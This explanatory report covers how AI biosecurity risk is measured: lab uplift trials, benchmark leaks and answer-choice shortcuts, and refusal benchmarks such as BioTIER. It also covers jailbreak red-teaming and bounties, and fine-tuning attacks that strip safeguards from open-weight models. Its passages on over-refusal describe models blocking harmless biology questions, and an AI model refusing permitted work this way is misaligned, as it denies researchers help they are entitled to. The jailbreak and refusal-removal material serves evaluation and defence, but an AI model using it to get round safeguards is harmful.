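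The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the group with models (5.2%) and five in the group without (6.6%) completed all three.

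The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but so few participants succeeded in either group that the trial could easily miss a real effect. Even if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The other results mostly suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the group with models finished about six days earlier on average. That group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

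After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people would succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often with models as without, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of 2025 could therefore slightly reduce success or more than double it, but they look very unlikely to increase it tenfold. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

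Researchers disagree about why the models helped so little. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND went back to the participants' chats and notebooks. In the DNA assembly task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people with models who ordered materials had ordered the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so it seemed that most had failed at the lab work. But many had ordered wrong pieces along with the right ones, and only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

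On this count, the success rate at the hands-on stage was 12 out of 29 (41%) instead of 12 out of 56 (21%). Wrong advice from the models explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably show a larger effect, but this is a prediction. The 29 may also have been the more careful workers, in which case the other participants would have done worse than 41% even with perfect advice.

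### How far the scores are from real risk

In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviews this literature and examines how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who spent years in biodefence work, admires the people doing the testing. The gap he describes is easy to see in the Active Site trial.

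Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Even the trial was easier than reality in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, not as one continuous project. Real risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and whether anyone stops them, and no test of a model can measure either.

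Help with one stage also makes less difference to the outcome of a long project. If a project has four stages and a novice has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all four is one in 16. A model that made one stage certain would double this to one in eight, a far less dramatic result than its perfect score on that stage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a comparable estimate from forecasters, who thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. This is opinion, but a doubling of that risk would be very serious.

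Defenders of proxy benchmarks can accept these limits and reply that the tests were meant to rule danger out. A model that can't answer harmless questions about basic virology is not going to guide anyone through a weapons project. A low score is reassuring, provided that the test covers something an attacker could not do without and the evaluators elicited the model's abilities well. A high score does not establish that the model is dangerous, but it means that the developer has to look further.

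This argument is sound for small or old models, and it saves a lot of money on trials. It stopped working for the leading models in 2025, when Anthropic could no longer use it for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Scores have since moved even further from the range that would suggest low risk. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, beat every individual human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

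Harder questions partly solve this problem. In a RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide information about new models, but that a set of difficult ones still does. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risk. Such questions can show which model is more capable and what has improved. But failing them doesn't show that a model is safe, because it may already know everything a novice needs.

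Tests could still rule out dangerous capability at the Critical level, where leading models have not clearly succeeded, but those tests are new and small, and some have no thresholds. At the lower level, people who think the risk is small now have to rely on obstacles outside the model, above all novices' lack of practical skill. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four others at SecureBio, 2026) argues that this is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the participants without a model learned to keep cells alive, which biologists had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, which gives some support to the other side. The trial used models from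 2025, and nobody can say how much lower the failure rate would be with current models until someone repeats it.

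## Why must test data be held out, and from whom?

A model's score on a biology test is evidence of its capability only if the model has not already seen the answers. Evaluators therefore hold test data out of the model's training data, because a leak would make the model look more capable than it is. They also keep the test data from the people who build the model's safeguards, since access to it could make the safeguards look stronger than they are. When evaluators simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model, they exclude the test data from the fine-tuning text so that the safeguards don't look weaker than they are.

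### Who must not see the test

Language models train on a large part of the public internet, so a benchmark that anyone can download may end up in the next model's training data, along with its answer key. The model can then repeat answers that it couldn't have worked out. In a capability evaluation, overestimating a model this way is less dangerous than underestimating it, because it leads the developer to be too careful. But it also makes comparisons between models unreliable, since a new model may beat an old one only because the benchmark was published after the old one was trained and before the new one was.

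One way to keep test data out of a model's training data is to test on data collected after the model's training cutoff. *ViroGym* (2026), a collection of tests for models of viral proteins, relies mostly on data that scientists gathered after 2020. For predictions about a pandemic, the researchers rank only models with a documented training cutoff before 2021, and they exclude ESM3, a 2024 model trained on later sequences. This method excludes the newest models, which are the ones people most want to know about. It also depends on good records of training cutoffs, and for one of the model families they kept, the researchers list a publication date of 2023 but no training cutoff.

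The developers of a safeguard can spoil a test without cheating. If they use a benchmark's questions to decide what a model should forget, the model will fail that benchmark but may still know all the hazardous information the questions leave out. This is a particular worry with WMDP-Bio, because its questions are deliberately harmless, and a safeguard fitted closely to them could leave the dangerous knowledge in place. A safeguard can also be fitted to the format of the questions. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) had models unlearn facts written as plain sentences and then tested them with multiple-choice questions, so that a model that had only stopped answering in one format would not be counted as having forgotten the facts.

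If a simulated attacker can train a model on the test questions, the model can seem to have regained knowledge when it has only memorised answers. Suppose a model has unlearned a subject and gets 25 out of 100 four-option questions right, which is what guessing would give. The attacker fine-tunes it on 80 of the questions with their answers, and the model then scores 85 out of 100. If it got all 80 of the practised questions right and only five of the other 20, it has memorised 80 answers and is still guessing at the rest, even though the total suggests that the safeguard has completely failed. If it had got 15 of the other 20 right, the attack would have recovered knowledge that the attacker didn't supply.

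Teaching a model new information should count as a successful attack if the evaluator wants to know how dangerous the model could become in an attacker's hands, since a real attacker is free to teach it anything. Even then, the evaluator needs unseen questions, because a model that has memorised an answer key is no more use to a criminal than the key itself. If the evaluator instead wants to know whether the model still held the knowledge before this teaching, a score on questions it has practised is no evidence.

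Withholding the exact test questions isn't enough if other questions give away the answers. Several WMDP questions relied on the same piece of information, and others tested skills that carry over between questions, so Deeb and Roger made a version with less overlap to use instead. Giving the attacker some facts and testing on other, independent ones also helps show whether knowledge has been removed from the model or only hidden.

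To check such a split, the evaluator can train a model that never knew any of the facts on the attacker's share and see whether it improves on the rest. Deeb and Roger did this with random birth years for invented people. The best score they could get was 31.2% on 157 questions, where chance is 25%. Guessing would produce about the same score in the luckiest of several runs. They acknowledge that sets of truly independent facts are hard to build and that the method doesn't work for skills such as programming. Much of laboratory troubleshooting is probably also a skill of this kind.

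### Shortcuts

A test can mislead even when nobody has seen it in advance. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP-Bio to compare language models they had trained from scratch with and without hazardous biology in the data. They found that always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Perhaps the question-writers took more care over the correct answers and added more qualifications to them.

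The answer choices also contained clues other than length. When the researchers showed three other language models the choices without the questions, the models still got between 50% and 55% right. Memorization can't explain all of these scores, because one model's developers report that its training data ended in December 2023, three months before the benchmark came out.

O'Brien and colleagues first repaired the test by dropping the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the choices alone. Three models guessing at random would all have been right on about 20 questions. The researchers' own unfiltered model scored 43% on the remaining 868 questions, down from 53% on the full set.

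Their other fix was to show the model only one answer at a time. The researchers gave it a question followed by one of the four answers and recorded the probability it assigned to the words of that answer. They repeated this for the other three answers and corrected for length, because each additional word lowers an answer's probability. The answer with the highest corrected probability counted as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, and kept 1,076. On these, the unfiltered model scored 36%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 46%, down from 72% on the full benchmark.

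Shortcuts don't account for that whole drop, because the model also loses the chance to compare options, which is a legitimate help to someone with partial knowledge of a subject. The set of 868 still includes questions with clues that only two of the three models used. Some of the 405 discarded questions may have been sound, because a model with relevant knowledge can sometimes identify a false statement among the choices without the question.

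The repairs matter most when researchers compare safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tested a strict filter and a more lenient one. The strictly filtered model scored slightly lower on the full benchmark (39.9% against 41.2%) but slightly higher on the 868 questions (34.7% against 33.9%). Chance could explain both differences. But the two models were almost eight points apart on the questions with shortcuts, so a developer who chose a filter by its full-benchmark score would have relied mostly on the questions that measure knowledge worst.

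In a failed experiment in the same paper, O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of deliberately false biology to the training data, expecting the models to do worse on the test, but the models often did better. False documents can't have taught them true facts, and the researchers suspect that training on text that sounds like biology made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. A gain of a few points after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned, or recovered, anything dangerous.

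Written answers remove these clues. SecureBio uses them in World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it. The drawback is that very few people can check the marking.

### One project behind the filter, the attack and the test

A harder problem in *Deep Ignorance* is that the filter, the attack and the test have the same origin. The group that wrote WMDP-Bio also collected 24,453 scientific papers on related subjects for unlearning research, including papers it had based the questions on. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from part of this collection and used the resulting list to filter their training data. They then used the collection as the attacker's fine-tuning text and measured the outcome with WMDP-Bio. They also used the benchmark to decide how long to train their models, stopping once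 the unfiltered one had reached 50% on it. The reuse is understandable, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

This arrangement probably makes the filter look more effective than it is, because keywords taken from the papers behind the questions should be unusually good at catching documents that would answer those questions. Hazardous text on subjects the WMDP project never covered could pass the filter, and testing on WMDP-Bio would not reveal it.

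The overlap also favours the attacker, who trains on papers that contain some of the answers. That makes the filtered models' resistance to fine-tuning more impressive. But nobody has measured either effect, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out. The WMDP project has not disclosed which question came from which paper, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't delete the overlap.

O'Brien and colleagues did check whether a filter that removes biology might also remove biology quizzes, so that the filtered model could score badly because it had less training on multiple-choice questions. They gave both models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items, after running the keyword filter over them. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed just under ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't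 explain it. They reasonably conclude that the filtered model most likely lacks knowledge of the material. But the check doesn't address shared origin, because a filter could remove a model's knowledge of the subjects in WMDP-Bio and leave its knowledge of other dangerous subjects intact.

The tests of the filter have a similar limit. The keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a held-out set, so it works on more than the particular papers it was built from. But the held-out documents also came from the WMDP collection, though some had been rewritten as lectures, articles or exams. A second set included ordinary web pages, but only ones the keyword list had already flagged, so those pages can't show what the list misses. For another experiment, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 new questions, again from papers in the collection.

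It is therefore uncertain how the filtered models would do on questions other experts wrote from other sources, and whether an attacker with different text would have more success. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they targeted performance on WMDP-Bio and did not try to define which knowledge is dangerous. Finding out would require a second set of questions and papers, compiled by people who had no part in the first.

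### Near and distant relatives

With genetic sequences, evaluators can control how similar the held-out material is to what the attacker trained on. Biologists group viruses into species, related species into a genus, and related genera into a family. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* uses this classification for a graded hold-out, in which the researchers repeat an attack with test material that is more and more distantly related to the training material.

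A random split would have been nearly useless, because almost any test sequence would have had a close copy in the training set. The dataset contained about 10.2 million sequences from 1,795 species, an average of about 5,700 per species, and the researchers had removed only exact duplicates.

The researchers used Evo 2, an open-weight genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data. In the near test, they fine-tuned it on all but one species of a genus and tested it on the held-out species. In the distant test, they fine-tuned it on all but one genus of a family and tested it on the held-out genus. In one of these runs, they also removed every sequence without a genus label, since some might have belonged to the held-out genus. They measured the model's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts a sequence better,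 and compared it with its perplexity on harmless sequences of a kind it had seen in its original training.

In the near test, perplexity on the missing species fell to the level of the harmless sequences within 50 training steps in both cases. At the greater distance, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20% in one case, leaving it still above the level of the harmless sequences, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in the other.

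The near result shows that leaving a single species out of the training data protects very little, because an attacker can make up for it with data from the species' relatives. Close relatives share much of their genetic sequence, so the attacker's data already contained much of the relevant information, and the result doesn't show that the model already knew the species. Success at the greater distance would have been stronger evidence of general understanding, and more worrying, because an attacker could then have used the model on viruses for which little data exists. The failure there is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker interested in the missing genus could train on its sequences directly if they were public, as they were in this study. The researchers also tested only two cases at each distance, and one of the held-out genera had just 220 sequences.

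Texts have no family tree to show how closely they are related, so evaluators have to judge for themselves how far the test questions are from the attacker's training text. For one of their tests, Deeb and Roger sorted the subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, into ten groups with little in common, gave the attacker four groups and tested the model on another. In the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, the test questions were close to the attacker's text, which included papers the questions were based on.

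### Private tests and outside scrutiny

The surest way to keep a test out of training data is not to publish it. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) introduces VirBench, a benchmark whose makers withhold the questions for this reason. They publish the code for running it, and researchers can ask them for the questions. VirBench is about finding public data on viruses, so withholding its questions protects only the scores, whereas withholding hazardous questions would also protect the public.

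But outsiders can't check a private test for faults. O'Brien and colleagues found the longest-answer problem, and Deeb and Roger found the overlapping questions, because WMDP-Bio was public. A private test with the same faults could produce misleading scores for years. A developer that owns the test also has a commercial interest in the result and can adjust its safeguards to the questions without anyone noticing. A private test may not stay private either, because running it on a hosted model requires sending the questions to the developer's servers.

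Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by using unpublished experimental results, such as the academics' results in OpenAI's Bio-Probe. If they write secret questions about published science instead, the model may still have read the underlying paper. The notes page *Dyno Therapeutics* describes a larger task based on unpublished results, which the gene-therapy company supplied for Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. The model receives a small set of measurements on unpublished genetic sequences, predicts how well other sequences will work, and then designs better ones. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology have taken the same test, which gives Anthropic a human baseline on material that was new to everyone.

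Such tests measure prediction and reasoning, so they can't replace tests of what a model knows. Once the academics publish their results, those results may enter the next round of training data, and OpenAI will need new ones. Few unpublished results are available, and checking an answer independently may mean repeating the experiment.

Secrecy can be easier to accept when an independent evaluator, and not just the developer, knows what is in the test. When SecureBio evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra, it took OpenAI's advice on how to get the best performance from the model but kept control of its methods. It compares its full report with AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments, and has published principles that extend this standard to all its model assessments. Developers can also disclose more. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared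 three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a list of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, and called for more openness where reports still gave little detail. Without publishing any dangerous questions, a developer can describe how it built a test, who wrote the questions, what experts scored and how well a model does from the answer choices alone, a figure that would have exposed the fault in WMDP-Bio.

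## How are the safeguards of a hosted model tested?

The developer of a hosted model can run several safeguards at once, so testers must choose whether to attack the whole system or one part of it. They must also choose what kind of user to imitate, from someone who asks a dangerous question once to someone willing to spend weeks trying to get past the safeguards.

### What is under test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fairly typical set of layered safeguards. The model is trained to refuse some requests. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for sensitive subjects and passes what it finds to a slower, specially trained model, which blocks answers that break the rules. Accounts that trigger these checks too often get a further automated review and sometimes a human one, after which OpenAI can restrict or ban them. Vetted research organisations can apply for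 looser rules.

Testing one layer alone can expose a weakness that the others hide, as it did when SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the filters off. But multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the failure rate of the whole system only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the model fails to refuse one dangerous request in ten, and the filter misses one in ten. One request in 100 gets past both if the mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does if the filter misses exactly the requests that the model fails to refuse. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its filters to make shared mistakes less likely, but finding out whether this worked requires testing the complete system.

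Account bans are awkward to include in such a test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend their time opening new ones instead of looking for weaknesses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing bans separately. In the main test, the organisers tell testers each time the system would have banned them and add a penalty to their recorded time. The penalty is based on how long a second team takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If an attack took ten hours of work and would have led to three bans, and a new account takes five hours to get, the attack counts as 25 hours. Some ways of getting an account would be illegal to try, so the developer has to rely on expert judgement for those.

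### The UK institute's principles

Before testing anything, a developer needs to decide what the safeguards are supposed to achieve. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from early 2025, start there. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must hold against. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use, including any that keep dangerous people off the system altogether and any that keep the other safeguards effective over time. (Protecting the model from theft is outside the scope of the principles.)

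Third, the developer gathers evidence, which can come from human attackers, automated attacks or fixed sets of questions. AISI wants outsiders to produce some of this evidence or at least assess it. Fourth, the developer plans regular retests, since people will find new attacks after release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards, shows its reasoning to outside reviewers, and if possible publishes a version of it without the sensitive parts.

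The process is sensible, but the developer chooses the requirement, and a modest requirement is easy to meet. AISI returned to this problem in May 2025, when it worked with Clymer and colleagues on their paper. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* is about two questions, which measurements of a safeguard should count and what result would be good enough for a given level of risk. Most published results still don't include an answer to the second question.

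### Asking the questions directly

*BioTIER*, a benchmark that SecureBio released in July 2026, provides the widest public comparison of how models respond to plain biological questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers checked the prompts in three rounds and kept only those they all agreed on.

BioTIER's prompts fall into three tiers of risk. The top tier has 249 prompts on the narrow range of subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe, and Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse these for practically everyone. The middle tier has 149 prompts about research that has scientific value but that someone could misuse, and a model should refuse these for the general public but answer them for verified researchers. The bottom tier has 144 harmless prompts, which a model should always answer. Each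 model gets a refuse score, the share of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that it declines, and a permit score, the share of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers.

SecureBio sends each prompt ten times, with no follow-up messages. If the developer's filter blocks the exchange, that counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models vote on whether the response contains what the user asked for. An answer surrounded by warnings still counts as an answer, and a vague reply that avoids the question counts as a refusal. The test does not check whether the answer is correct, so a model that gives wrong instructions gets the same refuse score as one that gives correct instructions.

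Refuse scores for the 52 models in the paper ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight of Anthropic's larger models scored above 90%, and most of OpenAI's full-size GPT-5 models scored between 65% and 75%. Smaller models from the same companies often scored much lower. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, scored 41.1%, probably because Anthropic chose to put the strongest safeguards on its most capable models.

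Among open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b had the highest refuse score, at 47.1%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, a newer open-weight model, refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, but these figures are averages across several categories of harm and can't be compared with BioTIER scores. All these figures describe the models as published, before anyone has trained the refusals away.

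An overall score can also hide a gap in one subject. About 43% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered were on a single theme in the top tier. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. SecureBio has not publicly named the theme. Developers may have overlooked the same subject because they rely on similar ideas of what is dangerous. If so, another layer of safeguards built on those ideas would not help.

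An attacker can choose the most permissive model available, so the strictest ones offer less protection than their scores suggest. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts in at least four of its ten tries, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Permissive models tend to be weaker and may give bad answers, which BioTIER would not detect, but the difference in ability is not large. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by around four months. A hosted model's safeguards therefore matter most for whatever it can do that freely available models can't do yet.

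### Refusing too much

The permit score is needed because a system that blocked every question would get a perfect refuse score but be useless to biologists. Anthropic defends the very broad filters that Claude Fable 5 had at launch by saying that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved them. The current filters still block some requests that are very likely harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. This affects scientists most. After the August update, Anthropic still considered Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Some of those scientists may switch to a model with weaker safeguards, which would give them worse help without making the public safer.

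Most models in the BioTIER paper answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best refuse score but the worst permit score, 76.3%. SecureBio deliberately drew ten of the 24 harmless themes from areas next to dangerous ones, such as biosafety and the general subject of biological weapons. Sonnet's mistaken refusals were mostly in those areas, so its score doesn't mean that it refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions. A developer might also disagree with SecureBio about which prompts a model should refuse. The permit score partly measures how far the two agree, so a score of 90% isn't necessarily worse than one of 99%.

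A model that refuses more hazardous prompts usually answers fewer harmless ones, but the size of this drop varies a great deal. When SecureBio ran BioTIER on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, the safeguarded system refused 82.9% of the hazardous prompts and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. The figures for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were 66.2% and 99%, so the refusal rate for hazardous prompts rose by almost 17 points while the answer rate for harmless ones fell by less than four.

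OpenAI's own biology tests also show stronger refusals and slightly more caution with harmless requests. Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for responding safely to the most severe requests, and 0.970 for requests that could serve good or bad ends. These tests did not include the outer filters, yet the model alone did better on them than the full system did on SecureBio's. The most likely explanation is that the tests measure different things. OpenAI asks whether a response is safe under its own policy, which leaves room for a careful, partial answer, while BioTIER counts any substantive answer as a failure. The prompts also differ. A refusal rate is hard to interpret unless the developer explains what it counted as a refusal and who wrote the questions.

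### Scores that change after release

A developer can change a hosted model's filters at any time without telling anyone. Marshall and colleagues noticed this while finishing their paper. On 2 July 2026 they retested four models that they had first tested only weeks before, using the same prompts and marking. Claude Opus 4.8's scores barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. None of the four permit scores changed by more than about two points.

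Gemini's results changed between the two runs, evidently because Google had added or tightened a filter. In the first run, every refusal came from the model itself, while in the second, nearly all of them were blocks by software outside it. Gemini still answered almost as many of the harmless prompts, which is the best evidence in the paper that developers can make a system safer without making it much less useful.

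SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports runs from 6 October to early November. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, an increase of about 28 prompts out of 144. Its refuse score stayed close to 99%. Over roughly the same period, the refuse score of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80%, and its permit score rose slightly. Both changes came from the outer filters. Most other models' scores were steady.

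Anthropic said in its next system card, on 9 November, that it had been reducing false alarms, so the improvement in Opus 5.5 was deliberate. But the October figure would have been badly out of date within a week for anyone using it to decide whether the model was fit for a biology department. Relying on Grok's early October score would have been more dangerous, because the system was less strict than the score suggested. System cards describe a product at launch or shortly before, so they can't include later changes like these.

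### People who are trying to get through

BioTIER measures how a system responds to direct questions. Marshall and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get help that the safeguards should block, so a model with a refuse score of 99% could still help someone who uses one. To test for this, developers bring in people to attack the system, which is called red-teaming. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one.

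Four private red-teaming companies looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI gave them more information than a customer gets, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. This makes the result more impressive, because an outside attacker wouldn't have that information. But OpenAI's account doesn't include how many hours the companies spent, so a reader can't tell whether the safeguards were strong or the test was short. The only detailed procedure OpenAI describes for judging the severity of a jailbreak is for cybersecurity, so the result is also less informative about biology than it first appears.

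OpenAI also attacked the model with software that searched for jailbreaks. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one specialised chip for almost 23 years, counting only the computing for the model under attack. In much of the internal testing, OpenAI's testers had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders cannot see. The searches found new jailbreaks, which got the model to help with attacks on software. OpenAI says it has put countermeasures in place.

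A company can also offer a reward to anyone who gets past its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five questions in a biosafety challenge without setting off the filters. It covered one product, and only accepted applicants could take part. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement.

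An unclaimed reward is some evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, and the evidence is stronger if many capable people tried. The full reward requires one prompt that gets all five answers, but an attacker needs only the answers useful to the project and can use a different prompt for each. Someone who got two of the five would have limited success, for which OpenAI might pay a smaller sum or nothing. The confidentiality agreement is reasonable because a published jailbreak would help criminals, but it means the public has to rely on what OpenAI chooses to announce.

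The most complete recent figures are for cybersecurity. SC Media reports that a public bounty on Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two narrower ones, both limited to particular, simpler tasks. The attempts averaged one every 36 seconds, so many were probably automated or slight variations on each other, and the hours may be more informative than the number of attempts. Developers could publish the same figures for biology without revealing any method.

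### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get harmful help and every one fails. The true success rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have been unlucky. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this limit, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures.

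Even a low success rate can be a problem, because an attacker can keep trying. If the true rate is just under 1%, someone who makes another 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its automated tests, where the attacker gets a fixed number of tries and the model passes only if it resists all of them.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those that real attackers would make. If the testers had ten ideas and tried each one 30 times with small changes, their 300 attempts might provide little more evidence than ten independent attempts. Ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. And if all the testers wrote in English, their result doesn't measure how well the safeguards work in other languages, however many attempts they made.

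*BioFirewall* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to mistaken refusals. BioFirewall is software that screens AI agents' plans for rewriting genomes. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which puts the rate of mistaken refusals below 1.03%. But its developers had built the plans by varying a few details in fixed templates, and they warn that the figure holds only if the plans count as independent. They had also found two cases outside this collection where the wording of a legitimate plan could lead to a refusal. They corrected both, but the 288 plans could not have revealed them because the plans hardly varied in wording.

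Attackers also learn from their failures and share their successes. The success rate may be close to zero until someone discovers a universal jailbreak, and then close to 100% for everyone who has a copy, until the developer blocks it. Evaluators can't predict that jump from the success rate of earlier attempts, so it makes more sense to measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues test safeguards with a set of requests that specialists have chosen to represent the ways someone might cause harm. Each tester works through the requests in any order, and the developer plots the number fulfilled against the hours spent. An answer scores 0 if it is no help and 1 if it is as helpful as the answer from a version of the model without safeguards. If the first request takes 40 hours and the next 20 take one hour in total, the tester has found something close to a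 universal jailbreak. If every request takes 40 hours, many people would do better to look for the information elsewhere.

The developer then compares these hours with the time a would-be attacker might be willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues consider a person working alone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so the result would not apply to a state laboratory. The testers have to be at least as capable and motivated as that person, or their hours will overestimate the time an attacker needs. The testers also keep working after release, so that the developer can strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes its limit. The weakest part of the estimate is how long attackers would persist, because it depends on expert opinion.

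## How large an attack budget should an evaluation of an open-weight model allow?

People who download a model can work on their own copy for as long as their money and patience last. Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the claim that a safeguard "resists fine-tuning" is only meaningful if the evaluator says how much fine-tuning it resisted. The attack budget is the data, training steps, computing power, money and skill that an evaluation grants its simulated attacker.

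The same defence can look excellent or useless depending on the attack budget, so a developer could mislead readers without saying anything false by publishing only a low-budget result. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and scored the tampered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. In one test, the attacker got at most 64 training steps, and only 2% of the training data was harmful. The attack raised the undefended model's score to 0.56 but the defended model's score to only 0.07. Without those limits, the defended model scored at least 0.82.

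### Units that don't agree

Researchers most often measure an attack's budget in training steps, but a step count is hard to interpret without the batch size. A thousand steps use 8,000 examples at a batch size of 8 and 64,000 at a batch size of 64. Examples also vary in length, from a one-line question to several pages of a scientific paper, so some researchers count tokens instead.

A token count can overstate how much text an attacker needs. In their longest attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps, but they used the same text twice, so an attacker would have to collect only about 152 million tokens. The computing cost still depends on the full 305 million.

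Computing time depends on the size of the model, since each step takes longer when there are more parameters to adjust. The price of that time depends on the rental market. Skill and access to data have no natural unit, so evaluators describe them in words, and two evaluators may mean very different things by "a skilled attacker". Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing and effort among the measures in use, and say the lack of a common measure is one reason results are hard to compare.

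The attacker's scarcest resource also depends on the safeguard. Removing refusals from a model that already has the knowledge takes very few examples (51 were enough for the Llama models in the safety gap study). If the developer left the knowledge out of the training data, the attacker has to supply it, and good text may be harder to get than computing power. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, but they don't know whether finding the data would delay an attacker for long.

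### From $200 to seven figures

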